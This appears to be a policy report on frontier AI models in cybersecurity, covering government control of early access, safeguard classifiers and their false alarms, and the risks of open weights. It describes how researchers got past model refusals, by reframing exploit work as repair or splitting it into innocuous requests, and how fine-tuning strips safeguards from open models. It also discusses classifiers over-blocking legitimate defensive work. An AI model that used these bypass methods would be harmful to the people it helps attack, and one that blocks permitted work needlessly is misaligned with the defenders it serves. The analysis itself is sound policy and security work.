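In August OpenAI reorganised the scheme into two tiers (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Blue gives members general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained specifically for security research, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of OpenAI's own set of advanced requests, such as writing a chain of exploits, while the Blue version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2%. A Blue member can review code and check patches,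 but someone who needs to prove that a flaw is exploitable will often need Red.

Approved individuals, as well as organisations, can join either tier. OpenAI checks their identity, monitors their use and makes them attest that their work is authorised. Since September 1, it has also required individual members to log in with a hardware security key, a small device that a thief would need in addition to the password.

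OpenAI's staff used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that an attacker could combine. They reported both to Google, which fixed the first, a missing safety check. They also found at least five flaws in a popular mobile operating system, three critical flaws in a database and more than 400 flaws in an operating system's kernel. In August, they were still working with partners and maintainers to get these fixed.

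OpenAI separately reported a much larger number of repairs. After Codex Security, the code-scanning tool that Daybreak builds on, scanned over 30,000 codebases, people had marked more than 70,000 of its findings as fixed. That count isn't comparable to Glasswing's because it goes back to March, before Daybreak existed, and includes findings of unknown severity.

### How officials came to influence the lists

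The government took an interest in Glasswing's membership before it had a framework for doing so. Futurism's *Myth or Mythos* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that officials opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to about 70 more organisations. They cited security, at a time when Anthropic was investigating possible unauthorised access to the model. One source also worried that extra users would take up computing capacity the government wanted. On May 1, Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported that the administration was already shaping policy on who could use the most advanced systems. A later dispute over members that Anthropic reportedly added without officials' approval suggests that officials had also been approving individual members.

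When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on June 26, it disclosed the government's request and said it had shared its partners' participation with officials, according to a statement quoted by the Center for American Progress. This could mean that OpenAI only told officials who the partners were, or that officials had a say in choosing them.

On July 17, nine days after news that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, CNBC reported that the White House was now deciding who received new models from both companies. CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter (Constantin, 2026). According to Quartz's (2026) summary of the report, companies would need Washington's agreement before including partners in any launch, and the decisions would go through Gold Eagle, the government's new cybersecurity clearinghouse. A White House official issued much the same denial as over GPT-5.6, saying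 that the companies alone decide the timing and scope of their releases.

The text of Executive Order 14409 gives each side some support. Section 3 lets developers "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners", so the order always allowed for officials to have some part in the selection. But this collaboration is voluntary, and the section doesn't mention the clearinghouse. The clearinghouse comes from section 2, which assigns it work on software flaws but gives it no authority over who receives a model. CNBC's sources may have confused the two programmes, or officials may have been using one office for both.

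The official's denial is hard to reconcile with the release of GPT-5.6, whose timing and scope changed because officials asked. But when OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber in August, it described its own checks on users and did not mention government approval. This is weak evidence that officials weren't involved, since companies don't always disclose such contacts. Officials probably have real influence over who first receives a major new model, while the companies still run most of their wider programmes themselves.

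### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

When many organisations search the same open-source library with similar models, they send its maintainer duplicate reports of the same bugs. The June order therefore directed the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to form a clearinghouse to coordinate searches and repairs. The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on July 14. CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that the Treasury manages it.

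The Gold Eagle clearinghouse receives reports of software flaws through a platform built on work by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. It merges duplicates and checks that each flaw is real. Engineers from government and industry then decide which flaws are most urgent and work with suppliers on fixes. Officials quoted in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* also planned to use closed models, including Mythos, to look for flaws. But SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and doesn't direct companies to fix anything.

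The Gold Eagle tool that CISA released in August is narrower than the launch had suggested. It sorts large numbers of AI-generated vulnerability reports within CISA's existing disclosure system, which people with conventional reports still use directly. Experts interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had promised too much but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

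There is little evidence yet of how much Gold Eagle has achieved. At the launch, the White House (2026) announced that it had begun to receive and rank flaws. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a September 3 guide from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains how companies can take part. Neither source gives the number of flaws that Gold Eagle has confirmed or helped patch.

Companies may also hesitate to report a flaw they cannot yet fix, because the report could leak or a regulator could use it against them. Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, told GovCIO Media & Research that there was little detail about how they would be protected. The main legal protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from some lawsuits when they share information about threats. A White House official called Gold Eagle "fundamentally challenged" without it.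 The act was due to expire on September 30, and Alger (2026), in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*, reported that the House had approved an extension only to December 11. In early December, companies could therefore count on at most another week of protection unless Congress acted again.

### Who is left out

Glasswing's criteria suit independent researchers badly, because they often test other people's software and have no important codebase of their own to name in an application. Anthropic's separate Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals use its public models without some of the usual safeguards, and in June the company planned to extend this to Mythos-level abilities for specific tasks. Daybreak now accepts individuals directly. These routes help most once a model is on sale. During a short preview like that of GPT-5.6, researchers who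 aren't among the few selected have to wait with the public, and the executive order doesn't reserve places for independent researchers.

Open-source maintainers have often received the model's reports without getting access to the model. Some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to write patches. Others asked for findings at once, and by May 22 Anthropic had sent 1,129 unchecked findings. Anthropic is also funding help with triage through the Open Source Security Foundation and has promised maintainers of critical projects priority in later expansions. OpenAI started Patch the Planet with the security firm Trail of Bits and some maintainers, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cyber Program with New Tools*.

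The executive order tells CISA to make security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate", easier to get for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. But a rural hospital buys its software and would have to wait for the supplier to fix any flaw that Mythos found. The hospital gains more if the supplier has early access and someone can install the update quickly. Glasswing's preference for suppliers therefore makes sense, though it leaves out small suppliers whose products run in only a few hundred clinics.

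Security companies can also bring the models to customers without their own experts. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes an expanded programme in which these companies build the models into the products and services they already sell. This reaches more organisations than if each had to apply for access, but only those that can pay for the products. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer at CISA, thought Gold Eagle could help towns and small utilities by passing on what better-equipped organisations had found.

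Allied countries gained access and lost it within two weeks. On June 2, Anthropic announced that it was expanding Glasswing. The new members were based in countries including Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, according to a Financial Times list repeated in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. Ten days after the announcement, the Commerce Department's order barred foreign governments, companies and individuals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, with no exception for allies, Axios reported.

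The order lasted only 18 days, but allied governments learned from it that a decision in Washington could cut off their defenders without warning. Britain's AISI was still able to test GPT-6 Astra before its September launch, so cooperation with at least one ally survived. But that arrangement was between OpenAI and a testing body, and it gave British hospitals and banks no early access. The June executive order doesn't mention allies. Leaving them out can also harm Americans, because a flaw in a German company's software can let an attacker into an American factory that uses it.

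### How short the list should be

The main argument for a short list is that every extra member is another way for the model to reach an attacker. Suppose each member has a 1% chance of letting an outsider in, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one leak is then

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39% with 50 members, and 1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87% with 200.

The 1% figure is invented, and good security could make the real rate much smaller, but at any similar rate, the risk grows quickly as members are added. The developer can cut off an intruder it notices, but the intruder might have written several exploits by then.

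A short list can also put the first patches where they protect the most people. A fix to Firefox reaches hundreds of millions of users through an automatic update. If too few people are available to check and repair flaws, adding a hundred organisations that can only find more flaws won't help much.

But businesses on the same list also get a valuable product early. Cisco, a Glasswing partner, sells security products, and a start-up that competes with it may have to build its own with an older model. Favouritism predates the government's involvement. Quartz noted that large business customers were among the most common beneficiaries when AI companies chose for themselves who got early access, and those companies have an obvious interest in pleasing their best customers.

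Letting the government choose who gets early access also risks political favouritism. The Center for American Progress gives two hypothetical examples: an administration could give the Republican National Committee a new model before an election and withhold it from the Democratic National Committee, or it could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. It argues that outsiders could not detect such favouritism while the rules and the access list were secret. When the government restored Mythos 5 to selected organisations, DW reported that the government had not disclosed how it vetted them or why it chose them.

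Keeping some members' names secret is reasonable, since attackers might target an organisation known to have a powerful hacking model, but this doesn't justify keeping the membership criteria secret. Officials could publish a rule requiring members to maintain widely used code, be able to ship fixes and meet stated security requirements. They could also let rejected applicants ask for a review. Anthropic has published at least a rough version of its own criteria without apparent harm.

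Limiting early access to a short list also becomes harder to justify as other models catch up. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing's planned membership was then about 200. Now that anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, excluding maintainers from Mythos 5 no longer keeps a model of that strength from attackers. A short list can still be worth having for newer and stronger models, but only for the few months before an open-weight model matches them.

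## Effects on defensive security work

Most people who defend computer systems don't get early access to models. They use whatever is commercially available, and government review can harm their work in four ways. They lose a tool when officials withhold or withdraw a model. They get a weaker tool if the developer blocks security tasks to win officials' approval. A nationality rule can bar them from using a model at all. And they may keep quiet about a weakness in a model if reporting it could get the model banned. The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline on June 12 raised all four problems, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

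### Why repairing software takes an attacker's skills

An attacker and a defender would find the missing check in the PDF invoice program the same way, by reading the code for places where outside data could end up where it shouldn't. To prove the flaw is real, the defender makes an invoice that crashes the program.

The defender also needs the bad invoice to test the repair. After adding the missing check, they open it in the old version, which should crash, and in the new version, which should reject it. Programmers often keep such a file as a permanent test in case someone later removes the check by accident. A well-tested fix therefore comes with a file that triggers the flaw, and an attacker who gets it has a head start on an exploit against everyone who hasn't updated.

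Finishing the exploit takes more skill, and most defenders never need to do it. But companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems and show how far an intruder could get. A tester differs from a criminal mainly in having the owner's permission, which a model cannot reliably verify from a request.

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published the four categories that its classifiers are meant to distinguish.

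| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, hiding from antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, penetration testing, finding flaws that other models miss | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
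| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, incident response, analysing malware | Allow |

Anthropic acknowledged that the high-risk category includes security professionals' everyday work. The company planned to block that work until it had better ways to limit it to trusted people.

### What Amazon's researchers did

In June, Katie Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report on Fable 5. She explained in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked several Anthropic models to review the code for security problems. Fable 5 refused, but it complied when they presented the task as ordinary repair work. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the patches.

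Moussouris concluded that this was not a bypass. In her view, the model had found a flaw, fixed it and tested the fix, which is what defenders most need it to do. She also argued that no developer could remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing software.

Anthropic chose Moussouris to read the report, although she told The Atlantic that the company wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). A bigger limitation is that the test used flaws the researchers already knew about, so the results cannot show whether the same approach would have helped Fable 5 find serious unknown flaws. Anthropic's later comparison with weaker models has the same limitation because it used the same flaws.

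### The open letter

On June 14, two days after the shutdown, more than 100 security experts and company leaders asked the government to lift the order, according to AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026). They wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. SC Media reported that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, led the group. The signatories were not all admirers of Anthropic and included the chief executive of VulnCheck, where a researcher later criticised Project Glasswing's record on fixes.

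In *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, Stamos, Abdine and colleagues (2026) accepted that AI had made it much easier to find and exploit flaws and that Mythos-class models were good at both, but denied that these models were uniquely good. As they understood it, Amazon's researchers had tested whether Fable 5 could tell that a piece of code was insecure, which any model must be able to do to write secure code. They said that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and the Chinese model Kimi could produce the same results. They also wrote that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones, and that China's government probably had better models in private.

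Moussouris said her fellow signatories had not read Amazon's report, so their claims about it were second-hand. Anthropic's tests later supported the claim that other models could reproduce the findings. The broader claim about Mythos-class models is weaker, since Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 could find and exploit flaws more effectively than any other model. The letter's arguments are also in tension, because if other models were nearly as good, the order did little to stop attackers, but defenders also lost less than the signatories suggested.

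Some signatories opposed AI regulation in general, but the group set four conditions for any rules on models. Regulators should base the rules on scientific evaluations developed with industry and academia, create them through a democratic process, enforce them openly and fairly while giving developers time to fix problems, and use them only as far as public safety requires.

The June order failed the conditions on process and enforcement. Lutnick imposed it in a private letter, and Anthropic had 90 minutes' notice. Companies could comment on a draft of the review framework that the White House completed in August, but the framework's text was secret, so outsiders could not judge whether it met the other conditions.

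### How much defenders lost in June

Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when it was shut down, so few security teams could have come to depend on it. When its classifiers flagged a request, the request went to an older model, Opus 4.8, which customers could still use directly during the shutdown. Anthropic later concluded that a successor, Fable 5.1, was almost no better than Opus 4.8 on hacking tests because its classifiers intervened so consistently. If Fable 5 worked the same way, defenders who needed help with exploits lost very little. Defenders who used it for secure programming and debugging lost more.

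Users of Mythos 5 lost much more. Stamos told Axios that only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous attack (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026). Fable 5, by contrast, could not find all the security bugs in the Linux kernel. Organisations on the government's list got Mythos 5 back after two weeks, while others waited longer.

The length of the shutdown is well documented, but the harm it did to defenders is not, and nobody has published an estimate of how many flaws went unfixed because of it. Within days of the order, Edgard Capdevielle, who heads the security company Nozomi Networks, predicted "a massive imbalance" between attackers and defenders.

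The effect of the nationality rule is even harder to isolate, because Anthropic cut off Americans as well. But such a rule could hinder security work. An open-source project may have maintainers in five countries, and if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, only the maintainers who were Americans or US permanent residents could have used the model to repair their shared code.

Foreign defenders also waited longer for Mythos 5. When the Commerce Department lifted the order on June 30, Anthropic had restored the model to a group of American organisations but was still working with officials on access for international partners. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a guide for security professionals who want looser safeguards, includes an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel access among its reasons for refusal. This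 is more careful than a test based on nationality, but it could still exclude an honest researcher because of the government she lives under.

### The case for blocking repair requests

The government has not published its technical reasons for the order, but there is a serious argument for caution. Attackers as well as defenders can use an explanation of a flaw or a script that tests whether a patch works. For example, GLM-5.3 built working attacks starting from Firefox's public fixes. A safeguard that allows any request described as repair work will also help attackers who describe their requests that way.

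Tests of Fable 5.1 give some support to this argument. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), contractors at Trajectory Labs made more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours, trying to get exploits for publicly known flaws. They never got a complete one from Fable 5.1 alone. However, they got a working exploit in each of four sessions where they split the work into requests that looked defensive or educational, without revealing the target or purpose to Fable 5.1, and used a weaker model to supply the missing steps.

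Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1's help. If so, these sessions added little danger, but a cautious official might want that expectation tested.

Officials could also argue that safeguards can improve, so a temporary ban gives the developer a reason to improve them. Moussouris had said the behaviour Amazon found could not meaningfully be fixed, but within three weeks Anthropic had a classifier that blocked it. She was right, however, that the fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

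### The new classifier and its false alarms

Fable 5's safeguards were strict even before the government intervened. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, said at launch that some legitimate security work might be routed away from the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic deliberately set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it called a safety margin. With this margin, a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers will usually reach only harmless material, but the classifiers also block more requests from honest users.

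Anthropic said that the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this was not a false-alarm rate, because it included correctly blocked requests. It was also an average over all users, many of whom never ask about security. However, Rob T. Lee, the research chief at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted his routine incident response, detection and basic forensic work. Anthropic later listed incident response as benign in its categories.

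The classifier that Anthropic added before Fable 5's return blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but the company admitted that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The weaker Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests instead. Anthropic said that when Amazon's technique does get through, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

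The new classifier is the clearest case of government pressure making a tool worse for defenders. Anthropic chose the launch safeguards itself, but it developed the classifier with officials while Fable 5 was banned. It published a figure for how well the classifier stopped Amazon's technique. It also acknowledged that the classifier causes additional false alarms, but it gave no figure for them when Fable 5 came back, so the size of the harm to defenders is unknown.

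In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris predicted that other American developers would copy these strict safeguards to avoid coming under export controls themselves. OpenAI did warn in September that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow, pause or stop it, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). But OpenAI had rated Astra's hacking abilities Critical, so it had enough reason to adopt strict safeguards regardless of what the US government did.

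Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its security interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1 and said some users would see about 60% fewer security interventions per session. To check the change, the company sampled security-related traffic from older models and had an AI model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5 had, though more than Anthropic's less capable models did.

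Some of the improvement came from Anthropic permitting more. Fable 5.1 lets every user look for flaws in source code, and its policy allows it to write inputs that demonstrate a flaw. Anthropic now permits much of what Amazon reported in June. Fable 5.1 was still on sale in October. Anthropic still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, which it considers more typical of attackers. That rule hinders independent researchers, who often test commercial products without the source code.

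### Why most blocked requests can be honest

A classifier that makes few mistakes can still block far more defenders than attackers, because attackers send so few of the requests. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 security requests and 0.1% of them are malicious. The classifier catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the honest ones. These rates are invented, but they show the problem:

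- Malicious requests blocked: 1,000 × 0.99 = 990
- Honest requests blocked: 999,000 × 0.05 = 49,950
- Honest share of blocked requests: 49,950 ÷ (49,950 + 990) ≈ 98%

Even if the classifier caught every malicious request, 98% of the requests it blocked would still be honest. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 1% would let through almost 40,000 more honest requests, but 91% of blocked requests would still be honest. When attackers are rare, most blocked requests will almost unavoidably be honest, so a high share of them does not by itself show that a classifier is badly designed.

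In this example, the classifier blocks about 50 legitimate requests for every malicious one. That may be worthwhile if the malicious request would have led to an attack on a hospital and each honest user only has to accept an answer from Opus 4.8, but it isn't if the attacker can get the same answer from another model.

Verifying users can reduce false alarms because it gives the developer information that the request lacks. Suppose four-fifths of the honest requests come from verified defenders, who get a looser classifier that blocks only 0.5% of honest requests, while everyone else gets the original classifier. Suppose also that one in ten malicious requests comes through a verified account, perhaps a stolen one, and that the looser classifier catches only half of those.

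| | Same classifier for everyone | Looser classifier for verified users |
|---|---|---|
| Honest requests blocked | 49,950 | 13,986 |
| Malicious requests blocked | 990 | 941 |
| Malicious requests missed | 10 | 59 |
| Honest share of blocked requests | 98% | 94% |

Verification removes 72% of the false alarms, but nearly six times as many malicious requests get through. The result depends heavily on how well the developer keeps attackers out of verified accounts. Attackers will want to steal these accounts most, so securing them matters as much as the identity check.

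Under the later version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), an independent researcher can use a government photo ID to apply for Defense Access, which covers analysing malware and confirming flaws. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Writing exploits requires Red Team Access, which is open only to organisations. Those reviews take at least two weeks, and high demand delayed them in the autumn. A researcher who works alone and needs an exploit to convince a sceptical manufacturer still can't get that help from Claude.

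A developer can also give defenders a model's findings without letting them query it directly. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code and list flaws, with suggested patches. Anthropic also promised $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software. Such a scanner is hard to turn into a general hacking assistant, but it can't help with problems its designers didn't foresee.

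### Reporting a weakness in a model

Researchers usually report a weakness privately so the developer can fix it before attackers find out. Amazon told Anthropic about its finding, but Amazon's chief executive also discussed it with officials, and a day later the government had the model taken down. A researcher who likes a product, or whose employer depends on it, could reasonably decide that reporting the next weakness isn't worth the risk of a takedown. Stamos and colleagues wrote that such research was meant to lead to continuous improvement, not a ban.

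So far this harm is only a prediction. Nobody has shown that researchers have stopped reporting weaknesses in models since June. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic invited more reports through HackerOne, a service companies use to receive them. If Anthropic published the numbers, a fall in useful submissions after a future ban would be good evidence for the prediction.

It would help if researchers could predict how the developer and the government would respond. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that runs from 0 to 4. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack would still take, and how easily someone could learn the technique. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other factors. Amazon's finding, as Anthropic describes it, would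 probably have scored 0. But Anthropic has an interest in how its own failures score, and the scale doesn't bind the Commerce Department.

The law partly protects researchers. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. The policy does not bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. It covers research into computer security flaws, and it's unclear how far that includes persuading a model to give a forbidden answer. In 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused to create a copyright-law exemption for people who test generative AI for bias and other harmful behaviour, partly on the view that the main obstacle to such testing was companies' control of their systems rather than copyright law. A developer can still close the account of a tester who breaks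 its terms of use.

Contracts can also keep defenders quiet. Anthropic changed its terms after Representative Josh Gottheimer raised concerns about whether defenders could share urgent threat information with trusted partners. Gottheimer argued in *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*, published by his office, that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks.

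Stronger legal protection for testers against lawsuits would be worthwhile, but it would not have changed what happened in June, when the government withdrew the product Amazon's researchers had tested but did not punish the researchers. The letter's request for time to fix problems addresses the fear of a withdrawal more directly.

### The precedent of the "intrusion software" controls

Export controls had threatened defensive security work once before. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that agree on lists of weapons and sensitive technology, which each member controls through its own laws. In December 2013 the group added tools for "intrusion software", partly to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. The term covered software that evades detection or defeats a computer's protections to take data or run an outsider's instructions, as many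 exploits do. The controls applied to systems for creating and delivering such software, and to the technical knowledge needed to develop it.

In May 2015, the US Commerce Department published a draft rule that would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. Researchers objected that a conversation with a foreign colleague about how an exploit worked could count as an export. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences to keep discussing flaws with its own staff and outside researchers. Companies under attack often share malware and exploit details across borders within hours, and could not wait weeks for permission.

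The department did not put the draft into force, and the United States renegotiated with the other members. Moussouris served on the American group of technical experts. In December 2017 the members exempted technical knowledge exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. The Commerce Department issued a rule in October 2021 with a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which took effect in March 2022. The exception lets most security work proceed without a licence but keeps tighter limits on some destinations and on government customers in countries such as China and Russia.

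Most of the harm that researchers warned about never happened in the United States, because they persuaded the department to abandon the draft. There was some harm elsewhere, as when legal complications led Hewlett-Packard to pull out of a 2015 phone-hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers showed manufacturers new flaws in return for prizes. The case is good evidence that export rules can unintentionally restrict defenders, but it doesn't show how much damage such a rule does once it is in force.

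The 2015 process was slow, but it let researchers object before the rule could do damage. In June 2026, defenders learned of the Fable 5 order when the model stopped working. The 2017 exemption is also hard to copy for AI models. It depends on a person's purpose, which investigators can examine later if they suspect a lie. A model has to answer within seconds, so a similar exemption would have to rely on verified users and records of what they did.

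### The request to pause cryptography research

Government pressure has also reached research that defenders use to find weaknesses before anyone can exploit them. The public learned of it in December, but *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that officials and AI companies had been discussing it privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption, and the administration asked the companies to pause this work. It was unclear whether all of them did, and the National Security Agency disputed reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

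In a joint statement published on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. They defended the research, arguing that cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried and failed to break it, and that a pause in one country would not stop researchers elsewhere from making the same discoveries.

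Secrecy is easier to justify here than it was for Fable 5, because a browser can update itself within a week, while replacing encryption takes far longer. Even Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish moving their own systems to the new standards until the first half of 2027. Officials can ask researchers to keep a method secret during that time without asking them to stop their research. Pausing the research could leave defenders unsure which systems to replace first.

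Both companies are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards may produce false alarms too. Anthropic already classes research tests of common encryption protocols as low-risk, a category in which Fable 5 blocked a large fraction of requests.

VandeHei also reported, without naming them, that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. Fable 5's users knew what they had lost and could argue for its return. If the government stops a model before anyone outside hears of it, defenders can't tell whether it would have helped them.

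## Why published weights are hard to test and control

The June order took Fable 5 offline within hours because every request went through servers Anthropic controlled. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can shut it down this way. A government that wants to review an open-weight model therefore has to judge, before publication, what other people might later do with it.

### What a developer gives up by publishing

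In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it published that August. When Casper, O'Brien and colleagues compared the two cases in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month.

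Developers can also no longer monitor a model's use once they publish its weights. The published model includes only the safeguards built into its weights, so whoever runs it can leave out a safeguard classifier, which is a separate program.

Further training can weaken a model's safeguards. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little more on a smaller collection of text, and most people do it for ordinary reasons, such as adapting a model to a hospital's notes. Even harmless fine-tuning can accidentally make a model refuse less often, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Other people disable the safeguards on purpose, and they have published thousands of these altered versions of open-weight language models.

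If the developer finds a flaw and publishes a corrected version, the correction protects only those who choose to install it, and anyone who wants the flaw can keep the old file.

Reviewers also can't rely much on tampering being difficult. Tse and colleagues sort potential users into four groups, from people who never change the weights to organisations with the resources of an AI developer. They point out that one skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified copy, called a derivative, for unskilled users to download. Z.ai, which helped develop the framework, publishes the GLM models and has a commercial interest in open release, so its acknowledgement of these problems is somewhat more credible.

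Defenders benefit from the same loss of control. A security team with its own copy of a model can keep using it whatever a government or developer decides, which Fable 5's customers could not do.

### Testing for the worst use

Counting how often an open-weight model refuses harmful requests mostly measures a safeguard that users can remove. For a meaningful test, evaluators have to first remove the refusals, then give the model useful tools and train it further in the dangerous subject before measuring what it can do.

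Before publishing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested what an adversary could do by retraining it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an adversary who could not build a comparable model from scratch but had skilled staff, OpenAI's own training methods and at least a million dollars for computing. The researchers first used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the answers the trainer wants. The retrained model refused almost no unsafe requests and was about as capable as before.

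The researchers then trained one version for biology and another for hacking. The biology version learned to search the web more effectively and practised on specialist questions, including some that involved finding errors the researchers had planted in laboratory procedures. The hacking version practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, using a command line and a web browser. The researchers blocked websites that gave away the solutions.

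For comparison, they tested three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level, which in biology means that a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

On OpenAI's biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss model beat o3 on one test by a single point and did worse on the rest. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with web access. It fell short of human experts at correcting faulty laboratory procedures. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model came close to gpt-oss as released.

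Hacking practice barely helped the model, which stayed below o3 on every test. Neither model could complete any of the simulated networks without hints. Removing refusals gained nothing because the model hadn't been refusing the hacking tasks. Most of its failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them.

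OpenAI's paper "Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add slightly to what open models could do in biology but would not significantly advance the frontier. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the model, along with its analysis of likely attackers and available safeguards.

OpenAI designed the attack, chose the comparisons and wanted to release the model, so an outside reviewer would have reason to repeat the test. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported this kind of fine-tuning test before release. There is also no accepted standard for such tests. Researchers have used different attacks and measures, which prompted the creation of *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit that compares 21 open models under nine kinds of tampering.

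The study's known errors could make the risk look higher or lower than it is. The researchers did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they underestimated what attackers could already do and probably overstated the marginal risk of gpt-oss. On the other hand, the hacking practice included no undiscovered flaws in real software, the tools were simple, and a determined adversary might have collected better training material. Tests also reflect only the methods available at the time, while someone who downloaded gpt-oss in 2025 can combine it with tools that appear in 2027.

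Wallace and colleagues acknowledged another problem with comparing each release to the last one. Suppose a government approves any open model that is at most 10% more capable than the best one already available. After eight such releases, the best open model could be 1.1^8 ≈ 2.1 times as capable as the best one at the start, even though no single release looked dangerous. A reviewer therefore needs an absolute limit on capability as well as a comparison.

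### Removing knowledge before training ends

A developer could get less alarming results from a worst-case test by preventing the model from learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with models of 6.9 billion parameters. They searched the training text for documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. In the strictest version, they removed every such document, about 8% of the main collection. In a milder version, they also used a small classifier to screen the flagged documents in the last part of training and kept those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

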